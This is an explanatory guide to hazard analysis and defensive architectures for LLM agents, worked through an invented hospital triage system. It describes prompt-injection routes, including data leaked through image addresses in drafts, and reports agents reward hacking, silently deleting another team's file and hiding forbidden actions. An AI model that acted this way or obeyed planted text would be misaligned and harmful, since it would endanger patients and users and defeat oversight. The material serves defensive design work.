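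Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's rule and covers more kinds of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally.

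An agent that needs all three without starting afresh should not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the owner's private mail. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, B by running it without real data, or C by having a person approve each message before it goes out. An agent can also change which of the three properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

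In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (simonw, 2025) objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. He argued that an agent can do harm without any private data if a stranger can make it change things. Meta accepted this and changed the diagram. Property B also mentions sensitive systems, which would cover many of the worst cases, but only if the organisation considers those systems sensitive. A hospital might well consider its patient records sensitive but not the order of messages in its inbox.

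The per-session limit also has a gap, because an agent that stores notes can carry an attacker's text from a session without dangerous tools into one that has them.

All three rules are about attackers. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, and she considers threat modelling poorly suited to finding harm that the system itself causes. ASD's ACSC and its partners give an example with no attacker: an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. Meta says that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or made-up facts. Someone should therefore check the list of paths twice, first for what an attacker could do and then for what could happen if everyone is honest and the model is wrong.

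### Boundaries that people leave off

A diagram that shows only the user, the model and the tools is often incomplete, because many systems also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input. Anyone who can get a document into the collection can therefore get text into that input, including the outside author of a file that an employee uploaded in good faith. Stored memory needs one arrow going in and another coming out, because text from one user's message may stay there for weeks before it affects the answer to someone else.

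Agents need trust boundaries between them even when the same organisation runs them all. If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first. Errors also spread this way without an attacker, when one agent makes something up and the next accepts it as true.

Untrusted text can also reach the model through tool descriptions. An agent reads a short description of each tool to decide which one to use, so whoever writes the description can add text to the model's input before anyone has used the tool. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. Some tools also load new software packages while they run, so their developers may not control everything in them.

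The map should note when the system checks each permission, as well as who has it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that handles customer support tickets keeps relying on permissions that the system checked at start-up. After an attacker compromises the agent's third-party scheduling component, the agent can still use sensitive account functions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

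The model's supplier belongs outside a trust boundary, no matter how much the hospital trusts it, because the supplier can change how the system handles every message without anyone at the hospital making a change.

The reviewer's screen is probably the easiest boundary to miss. Suppose the nurse's software displays drafts as web pages and loads any images in them. Someone forges a letter from an outside clinic and gets it into a patient's record, with hidden text telling the model to add an image to its next draft and put the patient's diagnoses in the image's address. The nurse's approval controls what goes to the patient, but the data leaks as soon as she opens the draft, even if she then rejects it. Showing drafts only as plain text would prevent this leak.

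### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Staff computers belong on the map as well. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.

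In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several fake interviews, they sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers.

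Press coverage has given the AI a larger role than these facts support. Landymore's (2026) headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, blames the hack on writing software by prompting an AI. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement, but he downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. The attackers did not use the internal AI tool until four months later, from another engineer's computer.

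Ori Segal, who runs a security company, gave a more careful reading in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He said the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool. The rest of the hack, including an overly broad permission to deploy software, did not require a model.

Constantin does not say what the AI tool was, what privileges it had or whether the attackers used prompt injection, so her account is not evidence of an injection attack. But in her account, an internal AI tool was on the route from one employee's computer to two others. A source or tool that only staff can use should therefore be marked "staff, and anyone who controls a staff computer".

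### The hospital's map

The table below shows the main entries on the hospital group's map, which is invented, like the system. Version A has no tools in the usual sense, but software uses each message's label to choose its queue, so the map lists the label as a tool.

| Source | Who can write to it | Tool reached | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's message, version A | Any patient, or anyone with a patient's password | Queue label, and a draft for the nurse | An urgent message sits in the routine queue and the patient dies |
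| Patient's message, version B | The same people | Queue label, sending replies, renewing prescriptions | A patient having a heart attack gets a reply telling her to wait, or a patient gets a dangerous medicine, and no nurse sees it |
| Letters in the medical record | Outside clinics, and anyone who can forge a letter from one | The same tools as the patient's message in each version | One letter distorts every later answer to that patient |
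| Guidance and reply templates | Staff who edit them, and anyone who controls their computers | Every tool in the version | The same dangerous mistake in thousands of messages |
| The model and its settings | The supplier | Every tool in the version | The same, with no change at the hospital to explain it |
| Answers from the medicines database, version B only | Pharmacy staff and the database's supplier | Sending replies, renewing prescriptions | A wrong dose for everyone who takes a certain medicine |

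In version B, a path runs from any patient's message through the model to the pharmacy without human review. A man who wants more sleeping tablets than his doctor allows can try to hijack the model with a message. If the renewal tool accepts any patient number, he can also try to get tablets in other people's names. Each attempt may be very unlikely to succeed against a current model, but he can keep trying.

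Version A has no such path. The model might draft a reply that promises the tablets, and a hurried nurse might send it, but a prescriber would still have to issue the prescription in a system the model cannot reach.

Version B breaks all three rules. A patient may ask for a renewal but may not approve one, so a model that reads her message should not approve one either. Version B also combines private records, text from outsiders and the power to send replies, the combination Willison warns about. It has all three of Meta's properties, and no one checks its actions.

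Version A's drafts pass Willison's and Meta's rules if a nurse approves each one and her screen shows only plain text. Its labels are harder to classify. Strictly speaking, moving a message in a queue changes state, so the labels also give version A all three of Meta's properties, which means someone should check them. A reviewer looking for attackers could easily dismiss this, because a patient who manipulates the label on his own message mostly just gets a nurse's attention sooner. Many patients doing this could delay everyone else, but that would soon become obvious.

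The same path carries a very different risk when there is no attacker. If the model labels the message from the man with the heavy arm as routine, he may die, even though no private data has leaked and nobody has exceeded their rights. The path to prescribing in version B can also cause harm without an attacker. A patient might ask for "the tablets I had in the spring", and the model might renew a blood thinner that her doctor has since replaced with a different one, so she takes both.

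The group could remove the path to prescribing by redesigning the renewal tool so that it only passes a request to a prescriber. Patients already have the right to make that request. The redesign would not affect the path from a patient's message to its label, which both versions share.

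## Finding the ways the system can fail

The map shows where text enters the hospital's system and what it can trigger. The group now has to work out what could go wrong along those paths. It can start quickly with a catalogue of known LLM failures, but the catalogue will miss some of the worst outcomes, which can happen even when the model and every other part work as intended. Finding those outcomes requires a more systematic method.

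### Nine failures and how they show themselves

The table applies nine common failures to version A, which labels messages and drafts replies. The examples are invented.

| Failure | Example | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A draft tells a patient that her blood test was normal, but she has not had one | Nothing, unless the nurse opens the record |
| Omission | A draft answers the complaint about parking and ignores the heavy arm | Nothing, unless the nurse reads the whole message |
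| Wrong but plausible advice | A draft gives a dose that suits most adults but not this patient's weak kidneys | Nothing, unless the nurse knows the medicine well |
| Instability between runs | The same message would get "urgent" on one run and "routine" on the next | Nothing, because the model normally reads each message once |
| Drift | After an update, the model labels more messages about breathlessness as routine | A slow change in the statistics, if someone keeps them |
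| Obeying planted text | A forged letter from a clinic changes the drafts for one patient | Often nothing |
| Shortcuts | The instructions ask for a short urgent queue, and the model labels doubtful messages as routine | An apparent improvement |
| Errors passed between agents | A second model summarises long messages and drops a symptom before the first model labels them | Nothing, because each model's log looks normal |
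| Outage | The supplier's service stops | Usually the whole failure, within minutes, though answers that break off halfway are easier to miss |

Staff will find most of these failures only by looking for them. They can compare a sample of drafts with the patients' records, run old messages through the model several times, and track the share of messages that it labels urgent each week. The group has to measure the rates of fabrication, omission and bad advice on its own messages, because they vary too much between tasks for anyone else's figures to be much use.

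How much the output varies also depends on the task and the instructions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had an LLM tool analyse the dangers of its own design three times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the number of dangerous actions it listed was 2.4% of the average with the fullest instructions, and up to 28% with others. They warn that fixing the seed does not guarantee identical output, since suppliers may process the same request differently.

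The September 2026 results for planted text differed widely between frontier models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for resisting instructions in outside material, compared with 99.99% for direct attacks. An agent that reads letters and web pages mainly faces attacks through outside material. In March, Gray Swan reported on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once.

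### Shortcuts and how they spread

An agent takes a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, when it satisfies whatever measures its success without properly doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report this.

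| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer should look up the exact model rather than rely on the company's name. An average can also hide differences between scenarios. A rate of 4% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others, which would badly mislead a buyer whose work resembles that one.

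Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested for hacking skills sometimes took forbidden actions, and that the models often did not admit it afterwards.

Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not enough to rely on it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A sentence such as "never label a message routine to shorten the queue" is therefore worth including in the hospital's prompt, but the group can't count it as a safeguard.

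Nobody knows how often agents misbehave at work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An LLM sorted them and rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and no one can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well.

Cheating also spreads when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

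The agents in those experiments had information that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which probably made the fault more likely. The result still matters to anyone who plans to have one agent check another. If the checker's rejections stay in a log that other agents read, the log can spread the fault. A rejected answer should go to a person or be stored where the agents can't read it.

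### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A catalogue starts from the model's faults. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, starts from the harm and works back. Leveson argued that most accidents in complex systems full of software begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. STPA therefore treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, takes control actions that affect a process, and gets feedback about the results. The analysis has six steps:

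1. Name the losses, which are the outcomes that nobody involved can accept.
2. Name the hazards that would lead to a loss if other conditions were bad enough.
3. Draw the control structure, with control actions going down and feedback coming up.
4. Go through each control action and find the ways in which it could be unsafe.
5. Write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about.
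6. Turn the results into constraints that someone can test.

In the fourth step, analysts ask four questions about every control action. Could a hazard arise if the controller doesn't take the action, if it does take it, if it takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if the action stops too soon or lasts too long?

### Working through "label as routine"

For the hospital, the loss is a patient's death or lasting injury because help came too late. The hazard is an urgent message waiting unread, especially in the routine queue.

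The clinical safety lead is at the top of the control structure. She chooses the model, writes its guidance and can switch it off. The nurses below her open messages, correct labels and send replies. The model is also a controller, because its label determines how soon a nurse opens a message. Drawing the feedback arrows already exposes a gap. A nurse who finds an urgent message in the routine queue will deal with it, but the design includes no step for telling the safety lead that the label was wrong, so she could believe for months that the model works well.

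The four questions give these results for the action "label as routine":

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The model labels hundreds of harmless messages as urgent, and a message about a heart attack waits behind them |
| Taken when unsafe | The model labels the message from the man with the heavy arm as routine |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | A patient splits a long message in two to fit the form, and the model labels the first part before the second arrives, when neither sounds urgent alone |
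| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | A patient writes again to say that the pain has spread, and the software files the new message under the old routine label |

A test of the model's accuracy would find the mislabelled message about the heavy arm, and perhaps the false alarms, but it would miss the other two failures because testers normally give a model one complete message at a time.

Each unsafe action can have several causes. The model might classify the patient's heavy arm as routine because every example in its guidance mentions the symptom in the first line. The record might contain an old letter attributing his arm pain to a bad shoulder. The supplier might have replaced the model overnight. Or the model might correctly answer "Urgent: possible heart attack", but the queue software, which is built for one-word answers, might treat anything it doesn't recognise as routine.

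Causal scenarios should also cover the people who could have stepped in. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI company whose oversight team can shut down a coding agent. The unsafe control action is ordering the shutdown after the agent has already done damage. The order could be late because the team sees the need but has to wait for the company's approval procedure, or because the warning sits in a queue before anyone gets it. Both could easily happen at the hospital, where a nurse might report a run of bad labels to a committee that meets once a month.

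The last step produces constraints. Words like "timely" and "adequate" are no use here, because two honest testers could disagree about whether the system complies. The hospital group could adopt these four, in which the numbers are invented:

1. A nurse opens every message within four hours of its arrival, whatever its label. Testers check the times in the message log.
2. The software puts a message in the routine queue only if the model returns exactly the word "routine" within 30 seconds. Every other message goes to the urgent queue. Testers feed the software blank, late, misspelt and overlong answers.
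3. If a patient writes again before a nurse has opened the earlier message, the software moves both to the urgent queue and shows them together. Testers send pairs of messages.
4. After any change to the model, its guidance or the format of the records, the model labels no live messages until it has relabelled 500 past urgent messages and called at most ten of them routine. Testers try to put a changed version into use without that result, and the software has to refuse.

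Four hours is far too long to wait with a heart attack, so the first constraint only limits the harm from a wrong label. The third will put some harmless messages in the urgent queue, because people also write twice about minor matters such as parking. The fourth works only if the group knows that something has changed. The supplier should have to announce changes in advance, and the group could also run a smaller set of test messages every morning in case the supplier fails to do so.

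STPA does not show how often any of this will happen, so analysts have to estimate the risk separately. It also depends on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would probably draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. The method makes those choices visible, so others can argue with them.

### Going part by part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, analysts start by listing every component, the ways each could fail, the effects of each failure and how anyone would notice it. Many then score each failure for severity, frequency and ease of detection to decide which to fix first.

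At the hospital, an FMEA would probably show that the queue's database could fill up and lose new messages. It might also show that a server whose clock is an hour wrong could sort messages in the wrong order. STPA's causal scenarios can include broken parts, but analysts who have drawn the queue software as a single box may overlook its disk or clock.

FMEA would probably miss the case of the patient whose second message inherits the label from her first. The form accepts her message, the model's first label was reasonable, and the software keeps related messages together as designed, so there is no failure to record in the FMEA table. Carlucci and colleagues decided against FMEA for this reason. They also rejected fault trees, which trace an accident back to failures of individual parts, on similar grounds.

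FMEA also suits an LLM poorly, because nobody can list all the ways it might write a bad sentence, and each new version makes old failure records less relevant. The hospital group should use STPA for the labels, the nurses and the procedures around them, and FMEA for the servers, databases and network connections. If it has time for only one, STPA is the better choice, because its IT staff already know how to look after a database.

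### What the methods found elsewhere

In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) of the German research organisation Fraunhofer used STPA to study LLM tools that help with analysis and decisions in safety work. They found important risks both in how the tools behave and in how engineers interact with them. They propose validation practices and training for engineers, but say that researchers still have to test whether these work. Training is the weaker of the two because trained engineers can still make mistakes when they are tired.

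Carlucci and colleagues went further in June 2026 and applied three methods to one case, an AI company that lets a coding agent change its own software. They used public documents to describe a hypothetical, generic company and assumed it already had monitoring, human review and restricted permissions.

A search for gaps in the companies' published safety plans, using System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), found about 50 points to question. The plans named someone who could expand the use of an AI system but nobody with matching authority to cut it back. They described limits on what agents may do, but not who keeps those limits up to date. The companies may have people in these roles, but outsiders cannot tell.

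STPA produced the late shutdown and other cases in which a sound decision takes effect too slowly. The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to danger although nothing has failed. It produced four patterns:

- Several safeguards weaken together. Staff grant exceptions, delete alarms that never seem to find anything and review more work with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety.
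- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent's own code gradually fills the codebase, including the tests, so its mistakes become part of the standard against which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

All four could occur at the hospital. For example, if staff turn the model's best drafts into reply templates, the templates will gradually pick up the model's patterns, including its mistakes, so a later draft that repeats an old mistake will look normal.

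These four patterns are candidates, not findings about how any company works, because FRAM is meant for observing real work and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They also assumed that the agent is not trying to evade its monitors. They dropped two other patterns that were unrealistic or ordinary software quality problems, and declined to rank the rest without data on how often they occur. But tests of the model alone would not have identified any of the four, and a hospital can check for each in its own records of exceptions, alarms and workload.

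### Whether an LLM can do the analysis

STPA is slow. A system with 12 control actions gives analysts 48 questions to answer before they write any causal scenarios, so they may want to delegate the work to an LLM. Two studies from 2026 suggest which parts to delegate.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested nine models on hazard analysis for cars. Its 3,000 cases come from real industrial projects, and all concern a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe what could happen, then rate how severe it would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, means the case needs no special safety measures, and levels A to D are increasingly strict.

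The best macro-F1 for the safety level was 0.261, where a perfect score is 1. The F1 score for a level is high only if the model finds most of the cases at that level and is usually right when it assigns that level. Macro-F1 averages these scores across the levels, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. A few simple rules, such as rating any collision with a pedestrian as most severe, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

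Some errors were dangerous because they understated the risk. When the models had three solved examples to follow, they rated 14.9% of the cases at levels A to C as QM. The rate rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues also asked them to write out their reasoning first, which people often do in the hope of a more careful answer.

The models' descriptions were better than their ratings, but still incomplete. The models were very good at listing who might get hurt. But when a second LLM compared their accounts of how the accident would unfold with the engineers' accounts, the best average score was only 0.200 out of 1. One model described a car running into the one ahead but left out the 33-metre distance between them, which affects whether the driver has time to brake.

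SAFARI covers only one malfunction. Its strongest model was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, and newer models may well do better. Two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions, so the task is not purely subjective.

In a paper published in July, Tetteh and colleagues divide the work differently. In their STPA tool, ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The LLM must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a combination. Other code then checks the result for vague constraints and for safety standards that aren't on a reference list, because LLMs sometimes invent standards.

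Models differed widely in how many unsafe control actions they listed. Across three test systems (a car's emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o listed an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A long list may contain trivial or mistaken entries, so these counts measure effort more than quality. The tool's written principles also raised the share of fully safe responses to requests designed to provoke bad analysis from 10% to 80%, though one in five responses was still not fully safe.

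The slots can also fail without a reader noticing. When one model's answers broke off halfway, the tool entered "not applicable" in eight slots. It logged the reason, but a reader who saw only the finished table could mistake those entries for a judgement that no danger existed. The table should show which slots are unfinished.

The hospital group could reasonably use such a tool to draft unsafe control actions and causal scenarios. The tool should preferably use a different model from the one that labels the messages, because the same model might miss the same problems in both jobs. The group should not let an LLM decide how severe a hazard is or remove one from the list. The nurses should also write their own list before they see the tool's, since people who start from a finished table tend to correct its entries and forget to ask what is missing.

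## Architectures that limit what a wrong output can do

The hospital group has a list of dangerous outputs, such as the label "routine" on the message about the heavy arm. It can't guarantee that the model never produces them, but it can control what happens next. A safeguard limits the harm only if it still works when the model is wrong. Designers can test this by imagining the worst output the model could produce and tracing its effects through the rest of the system. A prompt that forbids early renewals fails the test because it relies on the faulty model to follow it. A date check in the renewal software passes because it gives the same result whatever the model writes.

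In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to agents under attack. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they recommend building each agent for one narrow application.

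Flehmig and colleagues summarise three ways to build around an AI component that TR 5469, the ISO/IEC report behind the usage levels, suggests. Engineers can add a backup that uses no AI and switch to it when conditions become unsafe. They can add a supervisor that confines the AI to a safe set of actions. They can also run several AI components and combine their outputs, for example by a vote. The hydrogen system that Flehmig and colleagues designed also checks the format, range and integrity of its sensor data before the AI receives it. If that check fails, operators may act unnecessarily, but the separate emergency shutdown still works.

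### Guards that hold actions within limits

A deterministic guard is ordinary software, with no LLM in it, that permits, alters or blocks an action by fixed rules. If version B's model proposed a renewal, a guard could check four things before anything reached the pharmacy:

- The patient number is the one from the login.
- The medicine and dose match the patient's current list.
- The last supply should be running out.
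- No doctor's review is overdue.

The guard sends any proposal that fails a check to a prescriber. This protects against both mistakes and attacks. The man who wants extra sleeping tablets may persuade the model to propose anything, but the guard doesn't receive his message. However, someone has to maintain the rules, and patients with a good reason for an early supply, such as a long trip, have to wait. The guard also depends on its data. If a doctor stopped a medicine by letter and nobody updated the list, the guard will still approve a proposal to supply it.

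A guard that checks only which tool the agent is using gives little protection. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, while an attacker uses text elsewhere to instruct the agent to pay a different account. The tool and the amount are correct, so the guard has to check where the account number came from.

Li and colleagues' guard, ToolFence, does this. They tested it on proposed banking actions, some of them unauthorised. A permission that named only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorised proposals. Requiring each value to come from the right source reduced this to 85%, tying the permission to a stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 6%. Every legitimate proposal passed throughout. The source check looks weak here partly because they had added many proposals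 that reused a permission or used it at the wrong stage. In another test, removing the source check raised the success rate of attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%.

ToolFence is only partly deterministic. An LLM writes the permissions from the user's request, and another LLM can grant any that turn out to be missing. Without those extra grants, agents under attack completed 35.8% of their tasks instead of 44.3%. An office assistant may need this flexibility because nobody can predict what its user will ask for. For a hospital system that permits only a handful of actions, people can write the permissions themselves.

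### Switching to a conventional system or to manual work

CISA and its partner agencies want operators of industrial plants to be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They say operators should set safety and performance thresholds and switch back when the AI falls below them. They also want emergency procedures to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI.

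Such a switch has three parts: a detector outside the model, a mechanism that takes the model out of use, and a fallback that can do the work. All three have to act before the harm occurs. The fallback needs maintenance and practice even in years when nobody uses it, because staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run the process by hand. In some processes, the fallback can be to do nothing.

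This design handles outages well because software can detect them within seconds. Gradual faults are much harder to catch. Suppose the model normally labels 5.5 messages a day as urgent, and an update makes it miss half of them. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that urgent messages arrive independently.) If the hospital switches to manual work whenever the daily count is one or zero, it has about a one in four chance of noticing the fault each day. By the time the hospital notices, the model will have misfiled about 11 urgent messages on average. The same threshold would cause about ten false alarms a year while the model was working properly. Test messages with known answers would reveal such a large change sooner, but neither method can catch a single wrong label in time to help that patient.

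### One-way export, narrow tools and sandboxes

An organisation can also remove the connection that would let a wrong output do damage. CISA and its partners recommend that industrial sites push data out to AI systems without giving those systems persistent access to the control network. When data must reach the business network, they advise one-way transfers through a staging area that keeps an audit trail.

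If a water company exports its maintenance logs this way, even an attacker who took complete control of the model would have no direct route back to the plant's controllers. However, the model's data may be slightly old, and the model cannot adjust anything automatically. Its advice can still affect the plant if an engineer acts on it. The exported data can also leak, and process measurements can reveal a lot about what a plant is doing.

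The label has to come back, so the hospital cannot make its message system one-way. But it can restrict the return path by having the queue software accept only one of two words.

Narrow tools work on the same principle, but designers have to consider what several harmless tools can do together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant with only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving or renaming them. An attacker could still use it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, if an agent writes code to analyse a database, a sandbox can keep that code away from other systems, but private data can still leave in the agent's charts and answers.

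The strictest way to narrow a model's tools is what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern. The model responds to a request by choosing an action from a fixed list, and it never sees the result. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to link a customer to her last order or to the password page. Text in the order system cannot hijack the chatbot, because the chatbot never reads it. However, the chatbot cannot handle requests that its designers did not foresee.

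### Delayed actions and referral to a person

A delay leaves time to cancel an action before it takes effect. It helps only if new information could arrive in that time and a person or system would act on it. For example, the hospital could hold each automatic reply for 15 minutes and cancel it if the patient writes again. Delay is a poor safeguard where waiting is dangerous. Some actions also can't be fully reversed. A pharmacy can cancel an uncollected order, but it can't undo a dose that the patient has swallowed.

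Systems can also send some cases to a person. Many companies already route requests by difficulty, sending easy ones to a cheap model. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that routing should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. It would let a customer support assistant draft an explanation of a refund, but require a separate check before anyone pays the refund. It would also let systems refer a case after producing an answer, for instance when the evidence turns out to conflict.

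The weak point is the step that decides whether a case is serious or doubtful. If the model makes that decision, it can fail to send a message to the route with heavier checks for the same reason that it would have mislabelled the message. Fixed rules are more reliable where they can be written, such as a rule that sends every change of medicine to a prescriber.

Running the model several times and referring disagreements to a person catches some random errors. If each run has an independent 2% chance of a wrong label, a majority of three runs is wrong about 0.12% of the time. But if the model overlooks the mention of the arm because the message is mostly about parking, all three runs will probably agree on the wrong answer. Using different models helps somewhat, although they can miss the same things. For a safety decision, the hospital should treat a message as urgent if any run labels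 it urgent, rather than take a majority vote.

If the hospital's system referred 30% of its 550 daily messages to nurses, at three minutes each, they would need more than eight hours a day to handle them. This workload creates pressure to refer less. Abbas and colleagues show that the choice of performance measure can also change which system ranks higher. They compare a system that completes 20% of requests correctly at one cent per request with one that completes 90% at ten cents. If each correct answer is worth a dollar, the first system has the higher ratio of value to cost (20 against 9), but the second produces more value after subtracting cost (80 cents per request against 19). They compare only systems that already keep severe harms below a fixed limit, so an organisation can't use lower costs to justify more deaths.

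Abbas and colleagues also warn that a system short of computing capacity may skip its checks or cut off part of its input. The hospital should set its software to stop accepting the model's output rather than skip a check.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Determined attackers have beaten both filters and model training, so several research groups have tried to defend agents through their structure instead.

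The simplest of these designs fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The model writes a two-step plan: read the calendar, then email the boss at a given address. Ordinary software carries out those steps and no others. A malicious instruction in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, because the plan is already fixed. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to this method, adds that software can check the plan against fixed policies before any of it runs, but warns that the method is "no panacea". The calendar entry can still change the email's contents. The method also fails when a later step depends on what the agent finds.

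Willison proposed a stronger separation that uses two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and plans the actions, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the task is to find an address in a letter and write to it, the quarantined model extracts the address and ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then issue a command to email VAR1 without receiving the address. Instructions in the letter therefore cannot reach the privileged model, but the quarantined model may still extract the wrong address.

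CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this idea. The privileged model writes its plan as a short Python program. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program calls a tool, the interpreter checks these records against the organisation's policies. For example, a policy might forbid emailing anything derived from private notes to people without permission to read those notes. If a malicious letter gets the attacker's address into VAR1, the interpreter can refuse to send the notes there, even though the plan included sending an email.

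*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked definitions and proofs of some of these properties for several agent designs. When the plan is fixed, an injection cannot add a tool call. It can only corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. If the system does not record where values came from, the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. Records that track data but not the program's choices can still allow a leak. Suppose the program does one thing when an answer is 1 and another when it is 0. An injected instruction can make the answer match a private value, and an attacker who sees which action follows learns that value without receiving it.

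### What CaMeL costs and what it prevents

The early evidence for CaMeL came from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks and 35 attacker goals. According to the summary in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL resisted attacks much better than defences that limited the tools, marked untrusted text or repeated the user's request, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

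Later tests found a larger loss in task completion. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on the model Qwen3-max, it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 43.1%. In a runtime test, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a different set of professional tasks and found that completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Completion falls partly because the privileged model has to write a program for handling a tool's output before seeing what that output looks like, and stronger models seem to be better at this.

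CaMeL also did worse against other kinds of attack. On Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues recorded these success rates:

| Attack | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text on AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Injected text and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Long attacks spread over many records | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

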